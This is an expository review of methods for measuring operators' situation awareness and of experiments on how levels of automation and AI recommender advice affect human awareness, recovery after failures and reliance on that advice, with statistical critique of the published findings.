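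To check that the models' performance wasn't due to chance, the researchers shuffled the SA scores 50 times and trained new models on the shuffled data. None did as well as the originals at any level. This is a weak test for Level 2 (comprehension) in the first row of the table. The shuffled models averaged a Q² of −0.27 there, so the real model beat them with a Q² of 0.00, which predicting the average score every time would also achieve. The combined model's 0.29 is much better evidence that the signals carry information about comprehension.

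A more serious problem is that every participant appeared in both the training and test data. Some people have consistently larger pupils or higher probe scores than others. A model can learn to identify a person from her signals and predict her usual score without detecting any change in what she knows. Shuffling doesn't reveal this problem, because it also destroys the link between each person and her usual score.

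Averaging the scores adds to the problem. The score for the fifth freeze includes answers from the fourth, fifth and sixth, and the score for the sixth includes those from the fifth, sixth and seventh. If the fifth is in the training data and the sixth is in the test data, two of the three sets of answers behind the test score have already been used in training. The researchers did use predictions for left-out participants when choosing between models, but the accuracies they report are for new observations of people whose data was also used in training. To measure how well the method works on new people, they would have to leave some participants out entirely until the final test.

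Smith and colleagues hope that automation will eventually use such estimates to help the operator, for example by adding alerts when perception seems poor or predictive displays when projection seems poor. But their models estimate only how many questions a person would get right, not which ones. Software might respond to a low estimate by showing a controller more alerts, but it could not determine from the estimate that she had missed a thunderstorm.

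## How the measures compare and what they predict

A researcher testing a new weather display might freeze the simulator, phone the controller, ask an expert to watch her or give her a questionnaire, and these methods could disagree about whether the display helped. To choose among them, he needs to know how well each one meets four requirements:

- It should be sensitive, meaning that scores differ when people's SA really differs.
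- It should predict performance, because people who know more about the situation ought to do the job better on average.
- It should be reliable, meaning that a second set of equally good questions, or a second observer, would rank people in much the same order.
- It should leave the task, and the operator's SA, much as they were.

The sensitivity and reliability of an SA measure can be hard to check. To test sensitivity, researchers compare groups whose SA ought to differ, such as experts and novices. If the groups score the same, the measure may have missed a difference or there may have been none. To test reliability, researchers can't repeat the test a week later and expect the same score, because SA changes from minute to minute. But they can split the probes from each freeze into two random halves and see whether the same people do well on both.

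Unreliable measures also correlate weakly with everything else. If measures A and B have reliabilities r_A and r_B, then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A × r_B).

Two measures of exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, would therefore correlate at only 0.5.

### Endsley's comparison of SAGAT and SPAM

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covers 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or variants of them. Because Endsley created SAGAT, how she counted the studies deserves a close look.

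She calculated sensitivity as the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in SA that theory predicted. The share was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time probes. She found SAGAT and SPAM equally good at predicting performance.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of existing reviews in the journal *Human Factors*, reports that SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across all 152 relevant studies. It was 94% in the 64 studies that froze the task as Endsley recommends, analysed the answers by probe or by level, and had enough participants. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 79% in the other 88 studies.

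Comparing SAGAT's 94% with SPAM's 64% is fair only if the SPAM studies were screened as strictly. It is reasonable to exclude studies that misused the method, but larger samples make any measure look more sensitive. With all the SAGAT studies included, the gap is about 22 points instead of 30. The SPAM studies may also have tested smaller differences, which are harder for any measure to detect.

Experiments that use several measures at once have had mixed results. In an experiment by Endsley, Sollenberger and Stein, SAGAT distinguished an enhanced air traffic control display from a traditional one, while real-time probes and SART did not. In another by Jones and Endsley, all three measures distinguished an easy air-defence scenario from a demanding one.

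The evidence on disturbance also favours SAGAT. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, and SAGAT did so in none of 11. If the two methods were equally disruptive, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Still, these studies, like Endsley's own experiments with pilots, could have missed a moderate disturbance.

Endsley also concluded that SAGAT does not depend too much on memory, which is compatible with Gonzalez and Wimisberg's results for practised participants.

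### What happens when every result counts

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, challenged Endsley's claim that SA measures predict performance. Endsley had given a study 1 point if it found at least one significant positive correlation between SA and performance, half a point if its best result was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and 0 otherwise. A study with one significant positive correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as a study with ten out of ten.

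This rule makes success very likely. A typical paper in the set had 24 participants and reported three correlations for each SA measure. If the true correlation is 0.29, each result has a 41% chance of being significant, and the chance that at least one of three will be is

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79,

assuming the results are independent. Even if SA had nothing to do with performance, a study with ten correlations would have a 40% chance of earning the full point.

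Endsley then averaged only the correlations that had passed the significance test and got 0.46. This set a minimum size for the correlations she included, because with 24 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on her one-tailed test, or 0.27 to be marginally significant. When Bakdash and colleagues averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, they got 0.29.

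Even 0.29 may be too high. Fourteen papers tested another 139 correlations but left out the figures because they were not significant. Ten papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One of them had 10 participants but analysed its data as though it had 54.

Endsley adopted the rule because not every aspect of SA is relevant to every aspect of performance. For example, a controller's awareness of altitudes has no obvious connection with how politely she speaks to pilots. But Endsley used the results to decide which pairs were relevant. A researcher who instead predicts in advance which pairs should be related, such as awareness of altitude and altitude violations, can leave out the others without guaranteeing a favorable result.

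According to Bakdash and colleagues, the sensitivity figures are based on the same "at least one" rule. This could favour SAGAT over SPAM, because a SAGAT study that analyses ten probes separately has ten chances to find a difference between two displays, while a SPAM study that reports only speed and accuracy has two. If there were no real difference and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the SAGAT study would still count as a success about 40% of the time and the SPAM study about 10%. SAGAT may well be more sensitive, but part of its lead could come from running more tests.

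### Evidence for the other measures

*Measuring Situation Awareness* covers a much wider range of methods. It summarizes 14 systematic reviews, found in a search up to February 2025, that together drew on at least 477 original studies. It groups the 38 tools it identified into self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures. Most had little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the widest evidence of validity, and the paper recommends it as current best practice despite concerns about its usability.

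The evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from two reviews by Endsley. Many different researchers ran the 200 or more experiments in those reviews, which helps with doubts about who collected the data but doesn't answer the objection to how Endsley counted the results. Researchers also often validate other tools by checking whether they agree with SAGAT, which works in its favor.

Reliability is the biggest gap. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha for SAGAT, which reflects how consistently people perform across questions, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. The 14 reviews contained no reliability figures for SPAM or SART. A low alpha is hard to interpret here because it could mean either that the questions are poor or that they cover largely unrelated things.

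There is more evidence on the reliability of observer ratings, mostly from hospitals, where observers often rate SA alongside skills such as communication. Observers tend to agree less about SA than about the other skills, probably because SA is harder to observe.

Self-ratings have poor validity. In one study that used QUASA, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but got fewer of them right. Eye tracking does somewhat better. Ten studies compared it with SAGAT or a variant, and four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-movement measure. Eye trackers produce many measures, though, so one could correlate by chance.

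The reviews disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive, partly because they use the word differently. Those that looked at performance and workload found no harm, while others were concerned that it might alter SA itself or interrupt real work. The reviews also urge researchers to publish their probes so that others can reuse and check them.

Only four of the 14 reviews reported checking how well the original studies had been done, and those four found that quality varied a good deal.

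### Three measures on the same people

Salmon and colleagues compared three methods directly. They asked 20 university students to play a military commander, with the university campus as the battlefield. Simulated agents in the field sent in reports, and each student marked tall buildings, routes, hostile areas and events such as a fire or a sniper on a map. The researchers scored each map against an expert's version, which had 25 markers.

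The task froze at random moments so that the students could answer SAGAT-style probes. Afterwards, they filled in SART and answered questions from the critical decision method, an interview about a person's decisions and the information used to make them. The researchers turned each interview into a network of linked facts and scored it against an expert's network.

Only the SAGAT score correlated significantly with the accuracy of the map, at 0.66. With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. A good correlation is not surprising, because drawing the map largely meant recording what one knew about the battlefield. However, the perception probes, which overlapped most with the map, did not correlate significantly with it, whereas the comprehension probes did (0.69). The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about this difference.

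No two of the three methods correlated significantly. The correlations between SAGAT and SART, including their separate parts, ranged from −0.23 to 0.38. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the methods measured different things.

They may be right, but unreliable scores could also have lowered the correlations, and 20 people are too few to detect a modest relationship. If two measures truly correlated at 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four.

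Other experiments strengthen the case for their conclusion. Endsley and colleagues found no correlation between SAGAT and SART among fighter pilots. In the air traffic control experiment with the enhanced display, controllers who did better on SAGAT's comprehension and projection probes gave themselves lower SART ratings for understanding. Noise shouldn't produce a negative correlation like this, though it can hide a positive one. In the air-defence experiment, SAGAT correlated with real-time probes but not with SART. SAGAT and real-time probes both check answers against the facts, so it makes sense that they agree better with each other than with self-ratings.

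A researcher therefore can't substitute a questionnaire for probes. Averaging the two into one SA score would also be a mistake, because it would mix what operators know with how well informed they feel.

### How well SA predicts performance

Bakdash et al. (2021) followed the critique of Endsley with their own systematic review of ten SA measures, covering 678 correlations from 77 papers. The correlation between SA and performance averaged 0.26, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual results. They judged the link weak on average and suggested that the major theories of SA might need revising.

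Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) sound more positive in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, which combined 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. Only some of its 265 effect sizes concern performance, because it also covers seven factors that might influence SA. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since researchers often call a correlation of 0.3 moderate, and 0.26 is not far from that.

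A correlation of 0.26 is useful but small. If SA and performance both follow normal curves, an operator with above-average SA has about a 58% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The true relationship is probably stronger, because both scores contain measurement error. If each score had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43.

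Even with perfect measurement, the correlation between SA and performance would be well below 1, because performance also depends on other factors. One review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance in sport, perhaps because physical ability matters so much. An alert colleague or good software may also prevent a failure when an operator has lost track of events.

Software can hide the value of SA almost completely. Suppose a program recommends a safe solution to 95% of conflicts between aircraft. Controllers with good SA catch 80% of its bad recommendations, and controllers with poor SA catch only 20%. If controllers always accept the good recommendations, the outcomes look like this:

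| | Good SA | Poor SA |
|---|---|---|
| Safe when the software is right (95% of conflicts) | 100% | 100% |
| Safe when the software is wrong (5% of conflicts) | 80% | 20% |
| Safe overall | 99% | 96% |

Good SA makes controllers four times as likely to catch a dangerous recommendation. But if half the controllers have good SA, the correlation between SA and the outcome of a single conflict is only about 0.10. Researchers who look only at this correlation could miss the benefit, so they need to analyze the cases where the software is wrong separately.

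The correlation also doesn't show how much performance would improve if SA did. Poor performance can itself reduce SA, since a controller who lets traffic become disorganized then has more to keep track of. Bakdash and colleagues point out that an intervention that raises SA may not meaningfully improve performance, so tests of a new display should measure both.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it captures | What it needs | Main bias | Where it fits |
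|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze probes (SAGAT, SACRI) | What the operator knows at a given moment | Task analysis and a simulator that can stop | Marks people down for not memorising what they could look up | Comparing displays or automation in a simulator |
| Real-time probes (SPAM) | How quickly she can recall or find a fact | Task analysis and accurate timing | Busy operators answer late or postpone questions | Simulated work in which knowing where to look matters |
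| True/false probes with confidence ratings (QUASA) | What she knows and whether she recognises her mistakes | True and false statements of matched difficulty | Easy false statements inflate scores | Command posts and studies of overconfidence |
| Observer ratings (SABARS) | Behaviour that suggests good or poor SA | Several expert observers per person | Observers may rate general skill instead | Field exercises that nobody can interrupt |
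| Staged events | Whether she acts on a particular fact | A believable event with a clear expected response | Counts hesitant people as unaware | Testing whether information changes behaviour |
| Self-ratings (SART) | How well informed and how stretched she feels | A short questionnaire | People can't report gaps they don't know about | Measuring confidence alongside probes |
| Eye tracking | Where she looks | A calibrated tracker and steady lighting | People can look at something without taking it in | Finding displays that operators overlook |
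| Brain activity and other bodily signals | Patterns that tend to accompany high or low probe scores | Sensors and probe scores to train a model | Workload and tiredness affect the same signals | Research on continuous monitoring |

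## What probes show about people who supervise automation

When automation is nearly always right, operators who have lost track of events will usually still get good results. To measure how lost awareness affects performance, researchers therefore make the automation fail. They vary how much of the task it does, from none to all, and probe the operators' awareness while it is working. Then they stop the automation and time how long the operators take to make the next decision by hand or bring the system back under control.

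Probe scores and recovery time are both dependent variables in such an experiment, measured to see whether the automation changed them. The probes have to come before the failure because operators look back at the displays when something fails, and an operator who answers afterwards may report what she learned while recovering. But a freeze shortly before the failure can also rouse a daydreaming operator and improve her recovery. Careful experimenters therefore include some failures with no freeze before them.

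### Endsley and Kiris's navigation task

Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. There were five levels of automation:

- **Manual:** the participant decided without help.
- **Decision support:** the program made recommendations and the participant decided.
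- **Consent:** the program decided but needed the participant's agreement to act.
- **Monitored:** the program acted unless the participant vetoed its decision.
- **Full automation:** the program decided and acted, and the participant could not intervene.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer, and full automation caused the longest delays. The probes showed a similar pattern for Level 2 SA (comprehension), which was lower under automation, but Level 1 SA (perception) was not. Participants still knew the basic facts about their situation but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the decision.

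Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out an answer to receiving one. The Level 1 result supports this explanation, because participants who had become complacent and stopped watching should have missed basic facts too.

When operators still perceive the data but no longer comprehend it, the problem is hard for a designer to spot and hard to fix with a clearer display. Suppose an air traffic controller supervises software that detects conflicts. She can give the altitude and heading of two converging aircraft, and an eye tracker would show her looking at them regularly. But she hasn't worked out that their tracks cross, because the software normally does that. If it fails, she has to start from the raw positions, with perhaps four minutes left. Larger numbers on the screen won't help her much. She would benefit more from having to work out conflicts herself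 from time to time.

A researcher has to compare the two losses directly to show that automation harms comprehension more than perception. Suppose comprehension scores fall by 15 percentage points and perception scores by 8, each with a standard error of 6. Only the first fall is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 7 points with a standard error of about 8.5 (if the errors are independent), so the two losses could easily be the same size. Perception probes can also be so easy that nearly everyone gets them right, which would hide a loss of perception.

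The expert system's failure was also fairly benign, because participants knew they had to take over. When software keeps running and gives a bad recommendation, the operator first has to realise that something is wrong. Weak comprehension could do more harm in that case than a slow decision does after an obvious breakdown.

In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people work on a changing control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. This time, SA was higher when the computer made the decisions. This may be because handing over a decision frees attention, which a person can use to follow the situation or do something else. If so, the same change in automation could raise SA in one task and lower it in another.

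### What eighteen experiments add up to

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2014. To compare different systems, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. The degree is higher if the software reaches a later stage or has more authority within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For an air traffic controller, software might highlight certain aircraft, predict a conflict, recommend a turn or send the turn to the pilot.

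The researchers then ranked the outcomes, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, and calculated Kendall's tau. This is a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose operators have the best SA when they work by hand, the worst under full automation, and equal SA at three levels in between. Five conditions make ten pairs. Three of these are ties and the other seven all show lower SA with more automation, so

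τ = −7 / √(10 × 7) ≈ −0.84.

Endsley and Kiris's experiment received this value for both SA and recovery. The averages across experiments were much more modest:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
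| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

The SA result is one of the weaker ones that Onnasch and colleagues reported. SA fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The average was barely significant (p ≈ 0.05), and only because they used a one-tailed test, which can detect a change only in the expected direction. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the 11 values runs from about −0.66 to 0.07. They advised caution about the link with SA.

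Besides probes, they also counted questionnaires such as SART as evidence about SA, along with errors that suggested poor awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing. The questionnaires are a problem because self-ratings often disagree with probes. Counting the errors leads to the circular reasoning that worried Flach, because if accepting bad advice counts as low SA, low SA can't also explain why people accepted it.

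However, the scoring may have understated the effects. Many of the original experiments were small, so a real difference could easily fall short of statistical significance and count as a tie.

The most practical finding concerned the step from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that helps choose the action, and the average tau for performance after failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that operators should keep some part in choosing actions if a breakdown would be serious. This advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery after a breakdown, and Manzey, Onnasch and their colleague Juliane Reichenbach ran both. The result is a good reason to run more experiments, but two experiments by one group are too few for a reliable estimate of how much automating the choice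 of action harms performance after a failure.

### Why nuclear operators may differ

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional nuclear operators and did not find it. Kaber raised concerns about how inconsistent the individual experiments were. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather draw design principles from research in complex settings than from a general rule.

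Expertise might explain the missing trade-off. Professionals who lose track of what is happening can use their mental model of the plant to catch up quickly, which students who learned the task that morning can't do. Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts.

But experts have shown the trade-off elsewhere. Onnasch and colleagues cite as an example an experiment that Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder ran with pilots. An experiment by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman with professional air traffic controllers had a tau of zero on every outcome. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the overall pattern, though three experiments were probably too few to reveal one.

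Task realism seems a more promising explanation. In many laboratory experiments, the automated task is nearly all the participant has to do, so automating it leaves her watching a screen. A nuclear crew also has procedures to follow, alarms to check and colleagues to talk to, and automating one sequence of valve operations leaves most of that work in place. The crew may stay informed about the plant through that work. If so, operators' awareness depends on how much of their contact with the process the automation removes, and more advanced automation does not necessarily remove more.

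Low statistical power may also have contributed, because licensed operators are hard to recruit. Suppose ten crews each work with two degrees of automation. If the higher degree slows recovery by half a standard deviation of the differences between a crew's two results, the experiment has only about a 29% chance of detecting the slowdown. The effect would have to be about twice as large to raise that chance to 80%. A non-significant result from so few crews could rule out a very large trade-off but not a moderate one. Readers need the confidence interval to know which trade-offs remain plausible.

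Researchers can't easily separate expertise from realism, because realistic simulators usually come with professional operators. They could try by giving professionals a stripped-down version of the plant in which the automated sequence is the whole job. If the trade-off appeared there, expertise alone would not protect people from it, and the richness of the normal job would better explain its absence in nuclear control rooms. Researchers may have failed to find this one trade-off in control rooms because they were predicting from the wrong feature of the automation, so the failure is not strong evidence that performance in complex systems is unpredictable.

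### Probing people who work with an AI agent

Newer experiments often give the operator an AI "teammate" that does part of the work. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) studied how best to introduce people to such an agent. Each of the 60 participants played a surveillance game, flying one aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another. The pair had to determine which targets were hostile and identify those targets' weapons. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range, where an aircraft could lose health.

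The researchers divided participants into three groups of 20. One read a six-page description of the agent's methods, strengths and weaknesses, based on the "model cards" that developers write for machine learning models. Another practised with the agent for one round. The control group learned only how to command it. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

The game paused every minute, three times a round, for a freeze-probe survey. Participants answered questions about where the two aircraft were and how much health each had left. Over the four rounds, each participant received 12 surveys with 48 questions in total.

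SA scores were similar in all three groups, but participants who had read about the agent or practised with it were more likely than the control group to send it to identify weapons, a sensible choice because its aircraft withstood damage better. The differences between groups were largest in the first two rounds. Average game scores hardly differed, at 1,275 for the control group, 1,287 for the readers and 1,295 for those who had practised.

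Learning about an agent may still improve SA in ways these probes did not measure. The probes covered facts that every group could see on the same screen until it froze, and knowing how the agent picks its targets doesn't help anyone see where it is now. These are Level 1 probes, and the introductions should mainly have helped with Levels 2 and 3. The probes covered the agent's current status but not its goals, its ability to do its task or its projected actions, all of which the National Academies want operators to know about an AI system.

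The procedure may also have masked differences. The screen froze every minute instead of at random times, and the questions covered the same few facts, so a participant could learn to check both health levels just before each freeze.

Bowers and colleagues used a separate three-question quiz at the end to test whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour. One question was whether the agent would fly to a single nearby target or a distant cluster. The readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, the group that had practised 1.84 and the control group 1.50. The differences were not significant (p = 0.37). If every question had two possible answers, as the published example did, guessing would average 1.5 correct answers, so the control group may have known nothing useful about the agent's rules. Three questions are too few to measure the other groups' knowledge precisely.

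The quiz measured general knowledge of the agent, which is closer to a mental model than to SA. A participant might know the rules and still fail to apply them to the game in front of her. The same game could test this with freeze probes at higher levels:

- **Level 2:** Does the agent have enough health left to identify the weapon marked on this map and survive?
- **Level 3:** If you send no more commands, which target will the agent identify next?

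The Level 3 probe would be unusually easy to score. Because the agent follows fixed rules, the researchers could copy the state of the game at the freeze, run the copy forward without the participant's commands, and compare the participant's prediction with what the agent does. Leaving out the commands also keeps a good operator from making her own prediction wrong by preventing the event she predicted. For an agent whose behaviour varies, the researchers could run many copies and ask participants for the most likely target or for a probability.

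Keeping people involved with an agent can take their attention away from everything else. Seven participants in the game controlled the agent so closely, by sending it from point to point, that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed and took heavy damage. Probe scores broken down by style of play might show whether these participants knew their own health was falling. The comparison would be only suggestive, because participants chose their own style.

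Dividing attention is even harder when people supervise several agents. *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* reports two experiments in which people worked with an assistant that assigned unmanned vehicles and a system that held ships in position. People had lower SA when they supervised more agents and when the agents were of different kinds.

Researchers need to be careful when comparing probe scores across different numbers of agents, because adding agents also adds facts to know. An operator who can keep track of only four vehicles will score 100% on location probes when there are four vehicles and 50% when there are eight, though she knows four locations in both cases. The percentage is the right measure if she is responsible for all eight. To find out whether supervising more agents reduces the total amount she knows, researchers have to multiply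 the percentage by the number of vehicles.

In partly automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not. Findings also conflicted on whether the driver's workload differed from that of ordinary driving. Glances away from the road indicate what a driver could have missed. A probe question just before the car hands back control, such as whether there is a vehicle in the next lane, would show whether the driver had actually missed something.

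### Whether lost awareness causes slow recovery

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, automation lowered comprehension and slowed decisions after a failure. If the experimenter randomly assigned people to the levels of automation, that supports the claim that automation caused both effects. It does not support the claim that reduced SA slowed the decisions, because the experimenter did not randomly assign people to have good or poor SA.

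Automation affects more than situation awareness. Someone who has been watching, rather than working by hand, may need to remember how to do the task when the automation fails. She may also be bored or surprised. Any of these could slow her down even if she knew exactly what was happening.

A correlation across all participants doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people who work by hand average 80% on comprehension probes and take an average of 20 seconds to decide after a failure, while people who supervise automation average 60% and 30 seconds. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the two are uncorrelated. If the groups are the same size, the correlation across all participants is still −0.5, because the people who supervise automation have lower scores and longer times on average.

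Researchers should check whether people with better situation awareness recover faster within each level of automation. This rules out a correlation that comes only from the difference between groups, but ability could still explain the link, since a quick thinker may both understand more and recover sooner.

Seven experiments in the meta-analysis measured both SA and performance after a breakdown, which allows a rough check of whether the two are linked. Both got worse with more automation in three of the experiments, and neither did in another three. In the seventh, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, recovery got worse with more automation (tau = −1, the worst possible) while SA did not change. The taus for SA and recovery correlate at about 0.67 across the seven experiments, as one would expect if SA mattered. But with so few experiments the correlation is not significant (p ≈ 0.10),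 and the seventh suggests that recovery can suffer for other reasons, unless its measures of SA missed a change.

A much better test would change what operators know while keeping the automation the same. The simulator could freeze at the moment of failure and show half of the operators a short briefing on the facts they need, such as which aircraft are in conflict and how soon. The other half would spend the same time reading something irrelevant, so that both halves had an equal pause. The average recovery times might look like this:

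| | Had been working by hand | Had been supervising automation |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant briefing | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Relevant briefing | 19 seconds | 22 seconds |

The supervisors are 10 seconds slower than the people who had been working by hand, but only 3 seconds slower when they are briefed on the facts. Missing knowledge would then account for about 7 of the 10 seconds. The other 3 might come from lack of practice or from knowledge that the briefing left out.

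If the relevant briefing instead saved everyone 5 seconds, the times would be 15 and 25 seconds, and the gap would stay at 10 seconds. Knowledge would help people recover, but a lack of knowledge would not explain why supervisors were slower. The researcher would then have more reason to test whether regular manual practice closes the gap.

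## How world-state information changes reliance on recommendations

An operator who knows the relevant facts should recover faster when her software fails. That knowledge might also help her reject bad advice while the software is running, such as a recommendation to turn into a thunderstorm. Researchers have to score people's responses to good and bad advice separately to find out whether world-state information changes what they accept.

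### Scoring reliance

A recommendation is either correct or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Hit | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones they reject. An ideal operator would score 100% on both. The signal detection formulas for sensitivity and bias also apply, with "accept" in place of "report a drift".

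A simpler score is agreement, the share of all recommendations that she accepts. It can be very misleading. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 60 of them are right. Two controllers each accept 60:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Right decisions | 100 | 52 |

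With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means making the right decision. Controller A is therefore right every time. Controller B accepts 60% of recommendations whether they are correct or wrong, so she can't tell the two apart. She makes 52 right decisions, 36 by accepting correct recommendations and 16 by rejecting wrong ones. She would have made 60 by accepting every recommendation.

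An operator may also agree with advice because she had already reached the same conclusion. Researchers can check this by asking for her decision, showing her the advice and then asking again. If her first decision differs from the advice and her final one matches it, she has switched. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, measure the share of initial disagreements that end in a switch. They also use two scores that take account of who was right:

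- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right. It is the share in which she switches.
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her own answer.

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Researchers need both measures because someone who ignores all the AI's advice can still get an excellent RSR. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reports signs of this in a reanalysis of an experiment in which 244 people made 24 judgements about art. The AI's advice was wrong on five of the judgements, and accuracy on those five fell from 51% before people saw the advice to 34% afterwards. The people who did best on those five tended to do worse on the other 19, where the advice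 was right (rank correlation −0.42). Some of them were probably resisting advice in general, without recognising which advice was bad.

### The Mars landing experiments

The most direct tests of world-state information come from Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Like Endsley and Kiris, they thought operators lose understanding when software assesses the situation for them, so they wanted to return that task to operators.

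They ran two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who had to decide whether to land a probe or abort the landing. An "AI Mission Computer" advised them, although the researchers had fixed its answers in advance. There was no time limit, and each participant made ten decisions. A full trial had three steps:

1. The participant looked at three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere. She judged whether conditions were safe or risky, and the computer then told her its own judgement.
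2. She looked at six charts describing the proposed landing, including its heating and acceleration, with shading to mark dangerous values. She decided whether to land or abort.
3. The computer revealed its recommendation, and she made her final decision.

One group skipped the first step and had no world-state information. A second group saw the screens. A third saw the screens and answered a multiple-choice question about each one, such as what the weather was like near the landing zone. Some participants in every group also had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or "maybe".

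In the first experiment, the computer's recommendation was always right. Before people saw it, their decisions matched it about 60–85% of the time without world-state information and about 80–95% with it (p = 0.0001), so the information helped them reach the right decision by themselves. Seeing the recommendation made up for the missing information, and agreement then averaged around 90% in all three groups (p = 0.93).

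In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, their first report of this experiment, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh accordingly found no significant improvement in final performance. They also reported that people without information switched more often (p < 0.0001), and called this over-reliance. But over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and this computer's advice was always right, so every switch to its recommendation corrected a mistake.

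The difference in switching also follows largely from the difference in initial agreement. Suppose people without information agree with the computer on 72 of 100 decisions at first and on 90 at the end, while people with information go from 88 to 90. The first group has made at least 18 switches and the second may have made only 2, mostly because it started with fewer disagreements. Dividing the switches by the number of initial disagreements would have allowed for this. The researchers probably divided by all ten decisions instead because their test seems to include all 90 participants, and anyone who initially agreed with the computer on every decision would have had no disagreements to divide by.

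### When the advice was sometimes wrong

In the more informative second experiment, the computer was right only 60% of the time, and it failed in particular weather conditions that the researchers didn't reveal. World-state information did not significantly change overall final agreement (p = 0.08), but it did reduce agreement with wrong advice (p = 0.0006). With the information, people accepted close to 100% of the correct recommendations and about 40% of the wrong ones.

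Some illustrative numbers show how acceptance of wrong advice can fall sharply while overall agreement hardly moves:

| | Without world-state information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 40% |
| Overall agreement | 78% | 73% |
| Right decisions | 70% | 81% |

Accepting more good advice raises agreement, and accepting less bad advice lowers it, so the two improvements partly cancel out. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) later reported accuracy of about 70% and 80% for this task, which is close to the last row.

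An over-reliance rate of 40% is still high. Each participant received only four wrong recommendations, so on average they accepted between one and two of them despite having just looked at the weather.

In the first experiment, people who had the information also made more effort but found the task less frustrating. In the second, they rated the task as more effortful and more mentally demanding. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong, since the information did not improve final decisions when the advice was perfect.

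The results for trust are weaker than the published claims. The abstract says world-state information "accurately calibrated" people's trust, and the 2024 journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, makes a similar claim. But in the second experiment, trust in the computer's capabilities did not differ significantly between people with and without the information (p = 0.48).

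People may have refused particular recommendations without changing their opinion of the software. A controller who sees a storm can reject one recommended turn and still think her software is good at spotting conflicts. A questionnaire about the software in general, filled in at the end, would not detect these refusals.

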